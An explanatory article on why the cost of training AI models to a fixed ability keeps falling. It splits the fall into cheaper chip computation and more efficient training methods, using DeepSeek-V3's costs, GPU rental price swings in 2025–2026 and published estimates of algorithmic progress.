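# Falling AI training costs: what chips and algorithms each contribute, and whether a training lead can last

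## What a training run costs, and what it means for the cost to fall

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their abilities from training. A developer starts with a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feeds text through it, changing the parameters slightly at each step so that the network predicts the text a little better. This takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. The chips are expensive to rent and more expensive to buy, so it takes a rich company to train the most advanced models.

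The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls every year. Chips deliver more arithmetic per dollar, and better methods and data get the same result from less arithmetic. How much each contributes is disputed, and AI companies have a stake in the answer because a rival can match an ability once it can afford to train for it. Investors use the word "moat" for a lasting advantage that keeps rivals from competing away a firm's profits. Whether an expensive head start in training is a moat depends a good deal on how quickly the cost of matching it falls.

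### Counting the arithmetic

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP that went into training it. The usual definition, as in Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, covers only the final version of the system, so abandoned runs and pilot experiments do not count. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI models.)

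Most of that compute has traditionally gone to pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. Post-training then targets particular abilities and behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes a recent version of it in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using good examples and then reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. It then trained a single model to match the outputs of all the specialists, a technique called distillation.

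Developers follow the progress of pretraining by the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token one chance in eight would have a loss of ln 8, about 2.08. At one chance in four the loss would be 1.39. Loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow, and a scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to that fall. A common form is

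L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that come from fitting the formula to a set of training runs. E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. Because the other two terms shrink ever more slowly, each further cut in loss takes more compute than the last. The formula is useful for questions of cost because it converts loss into compute. If a new method reaches a loss that the old method would have reached only with three times the compute, the new method is worth a factor of three.

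For the compute itself there is a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting the operations for each token. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter, takes about twice as many, so Sevilla, Heim and colleagues multiply the 2 by 3. Only active parameters count because many current models are mixtures of experts, networks with many parallel parts that send each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token.

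Developers still use the rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) applies it and notes that it leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it, which came to about 2% of Beam's total. The rule also leaves out post-training, which is a larger omission. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act, but developers now rely much more on distillation, on text generated by other models, and on training models to reason. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, likewise attribute a growing share of recent improvement to techniques applied after the initial training. EU guidelines now call for developers to count synthetic data and fine-tuning along with pretraining, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies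 AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains. The rule therefore gives a fair estimate of all the training compute for a 2024 model, but its result for a 2026 model is safer to read as a minimum.

### DeepSeek-V3's bill

To get from FLOP to dollars, divide by the speed at which the chips really work and multiply by what they cost:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

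Peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for a chip's maximum speed, given here in FLOP per hour. Utilisation is the share of that peak a training run achieves. It is always well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other.

DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a good example for this calculation because DeepSeek published nearly all the inputs. It trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Pretraining took 2.664 million of them, extending the length of text the model can handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the total cost is $5.576 million.

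The hours can be checked against a second publication. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on the company's 2,048 chips ran at 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, which is almost exactly the reported pretraining time. Both figures come from DeepSeek, so the match is stronger evidence against an arithmetic error than against a false report.

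Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by 2.664 million chip-hours gives 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip. The H800's peak is about 989 trillion for 16-bit numbers, so the implied utilisation is 35%. Zhao and colleagues report 38.9%. The difference again comes from attention, because they count 250 billion FLOP per token and the rule of thumb gives 222 billion.

But DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast, and measured against that higher peak, utilisation is only about 17%. A utilisation figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which peak it uses. A chip with lower utilisation can also do more work if its peak is higher. Beam's developers reached 21% in steady pretraining, and restarts pulled the average down to 18%, compared with DeepSeek's 35%. But their chip, Nvidia's B300, has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second,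 so at 21% each chip performed about 470 trillion per second, compared with 343 trillion for each of DeepSeek's H800s.

Outsiders usually don't know how many chip-hours a training run used, so they must guess the utilisation to estimate them. Sevilla and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for language models. For V3's pretraining, that gives 3.1 million hours and $6.2 million, which is close enough for most purposes to the $5.3 million that DeepSeek's own hours imply. The price per hour is less certain than the utilisation. DeepSeek assumed $2, and at $4 the cost would double.

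The $5.6 million figure covers only part of the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek stated that it leaves out earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data, but many readers missed the caveat. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, wrote that the widely cited numbers were "not yet true", then added a note that he meant the public's reading of them, as DeepSeek had been open about the limits. The figure also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that chips and staff each cost tens of millions of dollars for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini.

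The DeepSeek engineers' own cost table prices a two-layer network for connecting 2,048 chips at about $9 million. The cables and switches alone, without the chips, would therefore cost more than the $5.6 million reported for the final training run. That figure is a rental price and covers only 57 days' use of such equipment. According to Heise's *DeepSeek*, a news report that draws on the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, it is probably only a small part of what DeepSeek spent in total.

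The figure is best read as the cost of one more run, or what a company would pay to rent the chips if it already had the training recipe, the data and the engineers, and the run worked the first time. This measure is narrow but useful because, unlike a firm's total spending, it can be compared from model to model. It excludes the cost of experiments, which is relevant to why leaders stay ahead.

### Three quantities that share a name

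"The cost of AI" can mean the cost of training a model to a fixed ability, the cost of training the most advanced model of the day, or the price of running a model once it exists. These change differently, even across DeepSeek's own models. The V3 price below is from Willison's *DeepSeek v3*, and the V4 prices are from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*.

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute by the rule | Price per million input tokens |
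|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $0.14 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | $1.74 |

One way to measure the fall in cost is to hold ability fixed. DeepSeek compared V4-Flash, before post-training, with V3.2, a later refinement of V3 that has the same 37 billion active parameters. Flash scored higher on 17 of 24 benchmarks, with about a quarter less training compute than even the original V3. The match in ability is only rough, since Flash was clearly worse on one coding test (56.8 against 63.9) and somewhat worse on a mathematics test. A quarter is also a modest saving for more than a year of progress, probably in part because DeepSeek chose to train a small model for longer. Flash was trained on some 2,500 tokens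 for each active parameter, against V3's 400. Training a small model for that long means spending extra on training to get a model that is cheap to run.

Older examples show steeper falls. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. The clearest case for a language model is GPT-2, which OpenAI trained in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, at a cost of about $43,000. In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model that beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests, using eight Nvidia H100 chips for three hours at a cost of about $73. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), puts the fall at 600-fold in seven years, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. These are single cases, and they slightly overstate the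 trend, because later teams are mainly trying to cut the cost, which the first team to reach an ability seldom tries to do.

The cost of training the most advanced models has risen instead. V4-Pro took about three times the compute of V3, which was a modest run for its time. xAI's Grok-3, released two months after V3, was the first model that Epoch AI estimates took over 10²⁶ FLOP, about 30 times as much as V3. Cottier and colleagues found that the dollar cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). They projected that single runs would cost over a billion dollars by 2027.

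This is consistent with the falling cost of a fixed ability. Pilz and colleagues write that a gain in efficiency has two effects. More people can afford a given level of performance (the access effect), and everyone gets more performance for the same money (the performance effect). The leading companies use the gain to get more performance, and they also raise their budgets.

The price of running a model is separate from the cost of training it. Processing a token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter, so a smaller model is cheaper to serve, and Flash is the cheapest of the three. But V4-Pro's price was more than six times V3's with only a third more active parameters, so compute per token can't explain the increase. A price per token also reflects the seller's margin and what customers are willing to pay. In spring 2026, OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.5, and Anthropic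 charged the same for Claude Opus 4.7. Running prices affect how much a training lead earns, but they are poor evidence of how much it would cost a competitor to match.

So when someone writes that training costs are falling, the claim is safe only for a fixed ability.

### Two factors

That cost splits into a product:

cost of a fixed ability = FLOP needed × dollars per FLOP

Better algorithms and data lower the first factor, the number of operations, and better hardware lowers the second, the price per operation. Pilz and colleagues describe the same relationship starting from the budget. The price-performance of hardware, meaning the computation it delivers per dollar, determines how many operations the money buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations produce. V3's pretraining took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP at about $1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ per FLOP, so a dollar bought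 about 600 million billion operations.

A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which came out five months before V3, isolates the first factor. All 405 billion of Llama's parameters are active, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the rule is 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 11 times V3's compute. Training took 30.8 million chip-hours, also 11 times V3's. The two companies' chips therefore did nearly the same amount of work per hour, and the whole saving came from needing fewer operations. By most early accounts, V3 was also the stronger model. Meta's model was not necessarily the cheapest way to reach that ability in mid-2024, so the elevenfold gain in five months should not be read as a rate of progress.

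Yearly changes in the two factors multiply. If, for illustration, the FLOP needed fall 3-fold a year and the dollars per FLOP fall 1.4-fold, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year. An ability that cost $100 million to train would then cost about $24 million a year later and under $6 million the year after that. Adding the percentage cuts overstates the fall. A 3-fold fall is a cut of 66.7% and a 1.4-fold fall is a cut of 28.6%, so adding them gives about 95%, or a roughly 21-fold fall, which is five times the correct figure.

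Some gains don't fit neatly under one factor in the formula. Utilisation is part of dollars per FLOP, yet a firm can raise it by running better software on the chips it already has. Number formats are even harder to classify. Pilz and colleagues count low-precision arithmetic as a hardware gain, worth up to a factor of ten. But Nvidia had supported 8-bit training for some time before V3, and according to Zhao and colleagues no open large model had used it. DeepSeek's engineers had to devise a finer way of rounding the numbers, and test it on two smaller models, before they could show that the loss in relative accuracy was under 0.25%. The gain therefore depended on both the chip and a new training method, and a researcher could count it under either factor. The choice doesn't change the total fall in cost, but it does change how much of the fall is credited to chips and how much to algorithms.

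## How better chips lower the price of computation

A developer that rents chips pays by the hour, so a FLOP gets cheaper when the hourly rate falls or when the chip does more arithmetic per hour. Most of the long-run gain has come from faster chips. Hourly rates rise and fall with the market, and they rose for much of 2026.

### What goes into a chip-hour

Most AI chips are GPUs (graphics processing units). Among them, Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has the best price records. IntuitionLabs, which collects published price guides, lists a single H100 at $25,000 to $31,000 in August 2026 and a server with eight of them at $250,000 to $320,000. The middle of the server range is about $36,000 per chip. The network between servers adds roughly $4,400 per chip, based on the DeepSeek engineers' price for connecting 2,048 chips. An owner therefore spends about $40,000 per H100, including its share of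 the server and network.

Over four years of continuous use, or about 35,000 hours, that comes to $1.14 an hour. Over six years it is $0.76. Nobody knows in advance when a chip will become too slow to be worth its space and electricity. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, financial analysts were still criticising cloud companies in autumn 2025 for assuming six years. Idle time also raises the hourly cost. If customers use the chip for only 80% of the four years, each paid hour has to recover $1.43.

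Electricity is a small part of the cost of computation. Rahman reports in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the H100 performs up to 1.4 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second for each watt. At its peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the chip would draw about 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling double this, and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running the chip for an hour uses about 11 cents of electricity. A 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency therefore doesn't save much money. It matters more to a data centre that can't get a larger power connection, because more efficient chips let it do more computation with the same power.

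Equipment and electricity together cost about $1.25 an hour over four years. The rest of the rent has to cover the building, staff, interest, idle time and profit. Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, so on these figures the remainder rose from 45 cents to $1.10.

The amount of computation a renter gets per dollar depends on the chip's peak speed and its utilisation, which depends partly on the network. If Nvidia doubles a chip's peak speed but the links between chips stay the same, utilisation will probably fall and the renter will get less than twice the computation.

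### Shorter numbers

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits, or binary digits, it uses for each number. A 32-bit number is precise to about seven decimal digits. Bfloat16, the 16-bit format developers commonly use for training, is precise to between two and three. A 4-bit number has only sixteen codes, and in the usual format the positive values are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6.

Chips multiply shorter numbers faster for much the same reason that short multiplications are easier by hand. Each digit of one number must be multiplied by each digit of the other, so the size of the circuit grows roughly with the square of the number of digits. Many more small multipliers therefore fit on the same piece of silicon. Short numbers also take less memory and less time to move. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the peak speed. The gain from 32 bits to 16 was much larger because Nvidia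 also added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Epoch AI's hardware table lists the H200, an H100 with more memory, with a peak of 67 trillion FLOP per second at 32 bits and 989 trillion at 16 bits, nearly 15 times as high.

The drawback of short number formats is rounding error. Training adds very small changes to the parameters, and in bfloat16 the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.003 to 1 gives 1 and the change is lost. Developers avoid this by multiplying in a short format but adding up the changes in a longer one. They also give each small block of numbers its own scale factor, so that large values don't overflow and small ones don't round to zero. DeepSeek used an 8-bit method of this kind for V3. A 4-bit format has so few values that the scaling has to be much more careful, so DeepSeek's success with 8 bits is not good evidence that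 4-bit training will work as well.

Shorter number formats need software to support them, and some steps of training have to stay in longer formats. If 80% of a run's time goes on multiplications that run twice as fast in 8 bits, the whole run speeds up 1.67-fold. DeepSeek's gain from 8-bit arithmetic is hard to measure from outside. V3's chips averaged 343 trillion FLOP per second each. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 16-bit numbers, and its figure of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for that run implies about 342 trillion per second per chip. But V3 is a mixture of experts, which has to send more data between chips, and it was trained on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links that Nvidia made for China. DeepSeek may therefore have needed 8-bit arithmetic just to match Meta's speed per chip.

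### How fast price-performance improves

Epoch AI's database of machine-learning hardware covered over 180 chips when last updated on 19 November 2026 (*AI chips*). It includes chips that trained a notable model, chips that cloud companies rent out for machine learning, and others clearly built for the purpose. Epoch AI takes speeds from manufacturers' datasheets and fills in release prices from sources such as news coverage and price archives. The 16-bit speed of these chips has risen 36% a year. Newer chips usually cost more, so the gain per dollar is smaller, at around 30% a year (Rahman 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*).

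Epoch AI has since produced a higher estimate by a different method. It combined the speeds and purchase prices of 24 AI chips with estimates of how many of each were sold, to find how much peak performance buyers got per dollar, on average, in each quarter. It found that this rose 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved from the H100 to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Because the trend is based on only three years and one big change of generation, different start and end dates would give a very different rate. But a longer comparison gives a similar result. The GB300, a Blackwell chip from 2025, has about 37 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's P100 from 2016, which is also a rise of about 49% a year.

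Older studies found slower progress, partly because they covered different chips. Epoch AI's earlier study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 found that performance per dollar doubled about every 2.5 years, an increase of 33% a year. Many of those GPUs were gaming cards. The GPUs that researchers typically used for machine learning improved faster, at about 40% a year. The fastest GPUs of their day improved more slowly, at about 26%, probably because buyers pay extra for the top model. The study also cites a 2019 estimate that performance per dollar doubled every 4.4 years, an increase of 17% a year.

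Number formats explain another part of the disagreement. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speed throughout, so that old and new chips are compared on the same task. But AI developers now do little of their arithmetic in 32 bits, so the series misses most of the improvement from the H200 to the B300, a late Blackwell chip. Between those chips, the 32-bit peak rose by only a fifth, to 80 trillion FLOP per second, while the 16-bit peak rose 2.3-fold.

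The 49% estimate adjusts for number formats by multiplying each chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations in 8 bits as in 16 gets the same score in both formats. A developer that also moves to shorter numbers gains more. Going from 16 bits to 8 over three years could add as much as 26% a year, which compounds with the 49% to give 88%. But the adjustment is imperfect for the newest chips. In Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 scores 2.33 times the H100 and the slightly older GB200 scores 1.76 times, although the GB300 and GB200 have about the same peak speed in 16 bits. Nvidia put the GB300's extra speed into 4-bit arithmetic, so a developer training in 16 bits gets little or none of it.

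The estimate also depends on whether a chip's price includes the seller's profit. Google's TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own data centres, provides nearly 6 times as much computation per dollar as the H100. But Epoch AI priced the TPU at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the H100's price includes Nvidia's profit, so some of the difference comes from Nvidia's margin rather than better engineering. Google does get cheap computation this way, but a customer who rents the same chip from Google also pays Google's margin.

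### One training run on three generations

Rental prices are a more direct measure for a developer without its own chips. The comparison here uses a fixed 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3, and assumes 35% utilisation of each chip's 16-bit peak.

| Chip | 16-bit peak per second | Chip-hours needed | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 trillion | 8.4 million | $1.60 | $13.4 million |
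| H100 (2022) | 989 trillion | 2.6 million | $2.82 | $7.5 million |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 trillion | 1.2 million | $3.68 | $4.3 million |

The H100 and B200 prices come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and date from about spring 2026. The A100 price is a stand-in, the median posted price in November 2026 for a group of chips from 2020 to 2023, including the A100 and H100, in Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. An A100 probably rents for less, but it would have to rent for under 90 cents to match the H100.

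Each new generation of chips cuts the cost of a given computation by a factor of about 1.8. With two years between generations, a dollar buys around a third more computation each year, close to Rahman's estimate. The number of chip-hours needed falls much faster than the bill because the owners of new chips charge more per hour.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. Beam's developers reached only 21% on the B300, which has the same 16-bit peak as the B200. At 21%, the B200 run takes 1.9 million hours and costs $7.1 million, only slightly less than the H100 run costs at 35%. A developer that moves to newer chips before its software can use them efficiently may save almost nothing.

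### When rents went up

The rent on an H100 fell for about two and a half years, as most people expected. One-year contracts cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023, $1.90 to $2.10 at the end of 2024, and $1.45 to $1.95 in October 2025, according to SemiAnalysis. (DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 was therefore about right for December 2024.) By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10 to $2.70, about where it had been two years earlier, even though the chip was by then four years old.

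The middle of the range rose 38% between October and March. For anyone renting H100s, that cancelled roughly a year of hardware progress.

SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand, especially from AI agents that run many steps at once, and to a shortage of memory chips. The shortage affects even H100s that already have their memory, because it makes new servers more expensive. By early 2026, contract prices for the main types of server memory were heading for four to five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected a good enough return, and customers who would have rented those new chips competed for the old ones. By March, SemiAnalysis could hardly find an H100, H200 or B200 to rent for any length of time.

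SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it has an interest in the subject, but other figures moved the same way. Tunguz, using an index from the firm Ornn, reported that the B200's rental price rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. The B200 run in the table would have cost $2.7 million at the first price and $5.8 million at the second, although the chip itself had not changed.

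List prices can hide a rise in contract prices. SemiAnalysis' composite index, which mixes advertised prices with its contract surveys, stayed at about $2.80 for the H100 from October to March, while contract prices rose by more than a third. Cloud companies seldom change their on-demand prices, and by February they had no on-demand H100s left to rent, so customers couldn't get the chip at the advertised price.

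Nebius, which rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia models by 17% to 21% from 1 October 2026, Scott (2026) reported in the Foreign Policy Journal. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices* found that list prices also rose at several other providers that month. In mid-October, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index and the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon's on-demand price was $6.88. DeepSeek's 2.788 million chip-hours would have cost $4.7 million on a typical contract in October 2025, and $19.2 million at Amazon's on-demand rate a year later.

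Rental prices rose most for the newest chips. In Sarı's index, the median posted price for chips from 2024 or later rose from $2.12 in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, while the median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose only from $1.35 to $1.60. Part of the increase for the newest chips must come from a change in which chips were on offer, since few Blackwell chips were available to rent in 2024. Even so, scarcity can wipe out the saving from a new generation. On the table's assumptions, a B200 is cheaper per FLOP than an H100 at $2.82 only if it rents for less than about $6.40. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's price at $9.52 in late November, although that is an "implied" price and may not be comparable with the H100 figure.

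There were signs by then that the shortage was easing. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers told the same outlet that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented. SpaceX cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11, according to Parekh (2026), who writes an industry newsletter. But EconoTimes figures show that prices for the H100, H200 and B200 all rose in the week to 28 November, so it is too early to say that prices are falling generally.

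Technical price-performance, meaning what a chip can do for what it costs to make or buy, has improved in every period that Epoch AI has studied. The rent per FLOP falls with these improvements over several years but can rise for months at a time, and a developer that needs to train a model this year pays the current rent. The price of using AI is not a reliable guide to that rent. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices plunged in 2026 while chip rents rose.

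The price rise affected some developers more than others. According to SemiAnalysis, the big AI companies sign for huge clusters four or five years ahead, while smaller ones mostly rent for one to three years. A company that had signed in 2025 kept its old price through the shortage. The big companies also renewed their contracts for older H100s, so those chips weren't available to the smaller developers looking for them.

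### What export controls do to the price

The United States restricts sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, so Chinese developers can pay much more for the same arithmetic. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with an earlier version of the limits. In Epoch AI's figures for the second quarter of 2025, the H20 delivered 0.32 times the H100's reference performance per dollar, compared with 0.99 for the H100 and 2.30 for the GB300. A Chinese company that could buy only H20s therefore paid about three times as much per unit of peak performance as an American company buying H100s, and about seven times as much as one buying GB300s. The H20 compares better at running finished models, where memory speed often matters more than arithmetic, but training depends heavily on arithmetic.

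DeepSeek trained V3 on H800 chips, which have the H100's full peak speed. Nvidia could sell the H800 in China until the American government tightened the rules in late 2023, so V3's $5.6 million training cost is a poor guide to what a Chinese developer starting now would pay.

Some Chinese companies have got round the controls by smuggling chips or renting them in South-East Asian data centres. Parekh writes that both routes are now closing, which may leave more chips for American companies in the short term. If so, the controls would raise the price of computation in China and lower it in the United States.

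A company may also be unable to get enough chips at any price. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own Ascend chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

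## Estimating algorithmic gains from the record of past models

Better chips explain only part of the fall in the cost of training a model to a given level of ability. The rest comes from training methods that need fewer operations, which is harder to measure because training methods, unlike chips, have no published performance specifications. Most estimates use past models with a known release date, training compute and test score. Researchers work out how much less compute the later models needed to reach the same score.

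In an early example from image recognition, Hernandez and Brown (2020) re-implemented popular open-source classifiers and compared them with AlexNet, the leading classifier of 2012. By 2019, training a classifier to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute, a fall of about 1.7-fold a year, or a halving roughly every 16 months. The comparison was simple because researchers had kept using the same test, a large collection of labelled photographs called ImageNet.

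### A scaling law with the date in it

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, asked the same question about text. They gathered results from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. The results came from two tests of how well a model predicts the next token, WikiText, which uses Wikipedia articles, and the older Penn Treebank. The analysis required each model's loss, publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data, which they had for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They used at most three models from any one paper, because near-copies are not independent evidence.

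Models rarely have exactly the same loss, so the researchers fitted one formula to all of them. They started from the usual scaling law, with N parameters and D training tokens, and assumed that better methods make each parameter and each training token count for more as time passes:

effective parameters = N × e^(gt)

effective data = D × e^(ht)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are yearly growth rates. A model with a billion parameters from a later year then behaves like a larger model from the reference year. Putting the effective quantities into the scaling law gives

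L = E + A/(N × e^(gt))^α + B/(D × e^(ht))^β

and the fit finds the values of g, h and the other constants that best match the recorded losses. (In most versions the researchers set E to zero, because their data couldn't pin it down. They found that this made little difference to the rate of progress.)

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, so effective compute (compute adjusted for the quality of the methods) grows at the rate g + h. The compute needed to reach a given loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (g + h) years. For example, if data efficiency doubled every 10 months and parameter efficiency every 40 months, effective compute would double every 8 months, because 1/10 + 1/40 = 1/8.

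The researchers tried about 90 versions of the formula. To compare them, they left out one model at a time and checked how well a fit to the rest predicted its loss. Their preferred version gave a halving time of 8.4 months, or a 2.7-fold fall each year.

The uncertainty is larger than the first version of the paper suggested. The March 2024 preprint gives a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months, or 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. The abstract published later that year gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64-fold to 1.5-fold a year. A 90% interval should be narrower than a 95% interval from the same analysis, so it looks as if the evidence became much worse.

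The two intervals cover different things. The preprint's abstract gives the interval for the preferred formula alone, while the published abstract gives a wider range from pooling the results of many versions of the formula. The pooled results have a median halving time of 7.5 months and a range of 1.7 to 22.5. (The published paper calls this a 95% interval in one place and a 90% interval in another.) For the preferred formula alone, the published paper gives a halving time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3. The preprint had already found a range of 1.5 to 17.6 months when it pooled its ten best versions, so most of the extra uncertainty was there from the start and comes from not knowing which formula is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* adds that the wider interval also reflects updated data, and that a bug an outside economist found in the code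 made little difference.

The older interval is still in use. The International AI Safety Report gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, which matches the preprint, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 8.4-month figure with its original interval. Both make the estimate look more precise than the researchers who produced it now think it is.

Ho and colleagues also compared some models directly, without the formula. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a large model from 2019, halved every 11.7 months. For ALiBi, a later model, the halving time was 16.6 months. These are efficiency gains of 2.0-fold and 1.7-fold a year, so the usual summary of threefold a year may be somewhat high for this period. Each estimate rests on only a handful of models.

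Extending the trend over long periods is riskier. At the pooled rate, methods would have improved 22,000-fold between 2014 and 2023, but the researchers saw no gain as large as 10,000-fold in their data. The formula assumes a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one, but some gains depend on the size of the run.

The method also gives imprecise estimates for individual inventions. Ho and colleagues used it to estimate the effect of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. They estimated its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise under the older designs to match it, at 9.6, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The fit also can't distinguish better training data from better use of the same data. The published version attributes almost all the improvement to the data side,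 but according to Epoch AI, small changes to the fitting procedure could attribute it to parameters instead, though the estimated total was more stable than this split.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Predicting Wikipedia text is a narrow test. Users care more about whether a model can solve problems or write working code, which researchers measure with benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). But within a year or two, the best models get nearly everything right on most benchmarks. No benchmark can usefully compare GPT-2 with GPT-5, because any test that GPT-2 can partly pass is far too easy for GPT-5.

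Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get round this by placing models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Much stronger models score close to 100% and much weaker ones close to 0%, and the slope determines how quickly the score changes in between.

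The researchers fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Many models were scored on both an easier and a harder test, which links the two tests. Chains of these links connect models with no test in common. To fix the scale, the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. On a made-up benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 4, GPT-4 would score about 17% and GPT-5 about 93%.

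To get from capability to compute, they used a second formula:

C = k × ln F + b

F is the training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within each generation, Meta trained models of several sizes with the same methods and data, so the differences in capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. With k fixed, b can be calculated for every other model. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year.

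A year of better methods therefore raised capability by 0.297. A developer would have to multiply its compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 5.9, to get the same rise from compute alone. Rounded, this gives the estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year.

The result is very sensitive to k, because k is in the exponent. With the same yearly rise in b, a k of 0.20 would give 4.4-fold and a k of 0.12 would give 12-fold. The researchers also tried other ways of estimating k, with these results:

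| Source of k | Value of k | Yearly fall in compute (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| First Llama models | 0.18 | 5-fold (2 to 10) |
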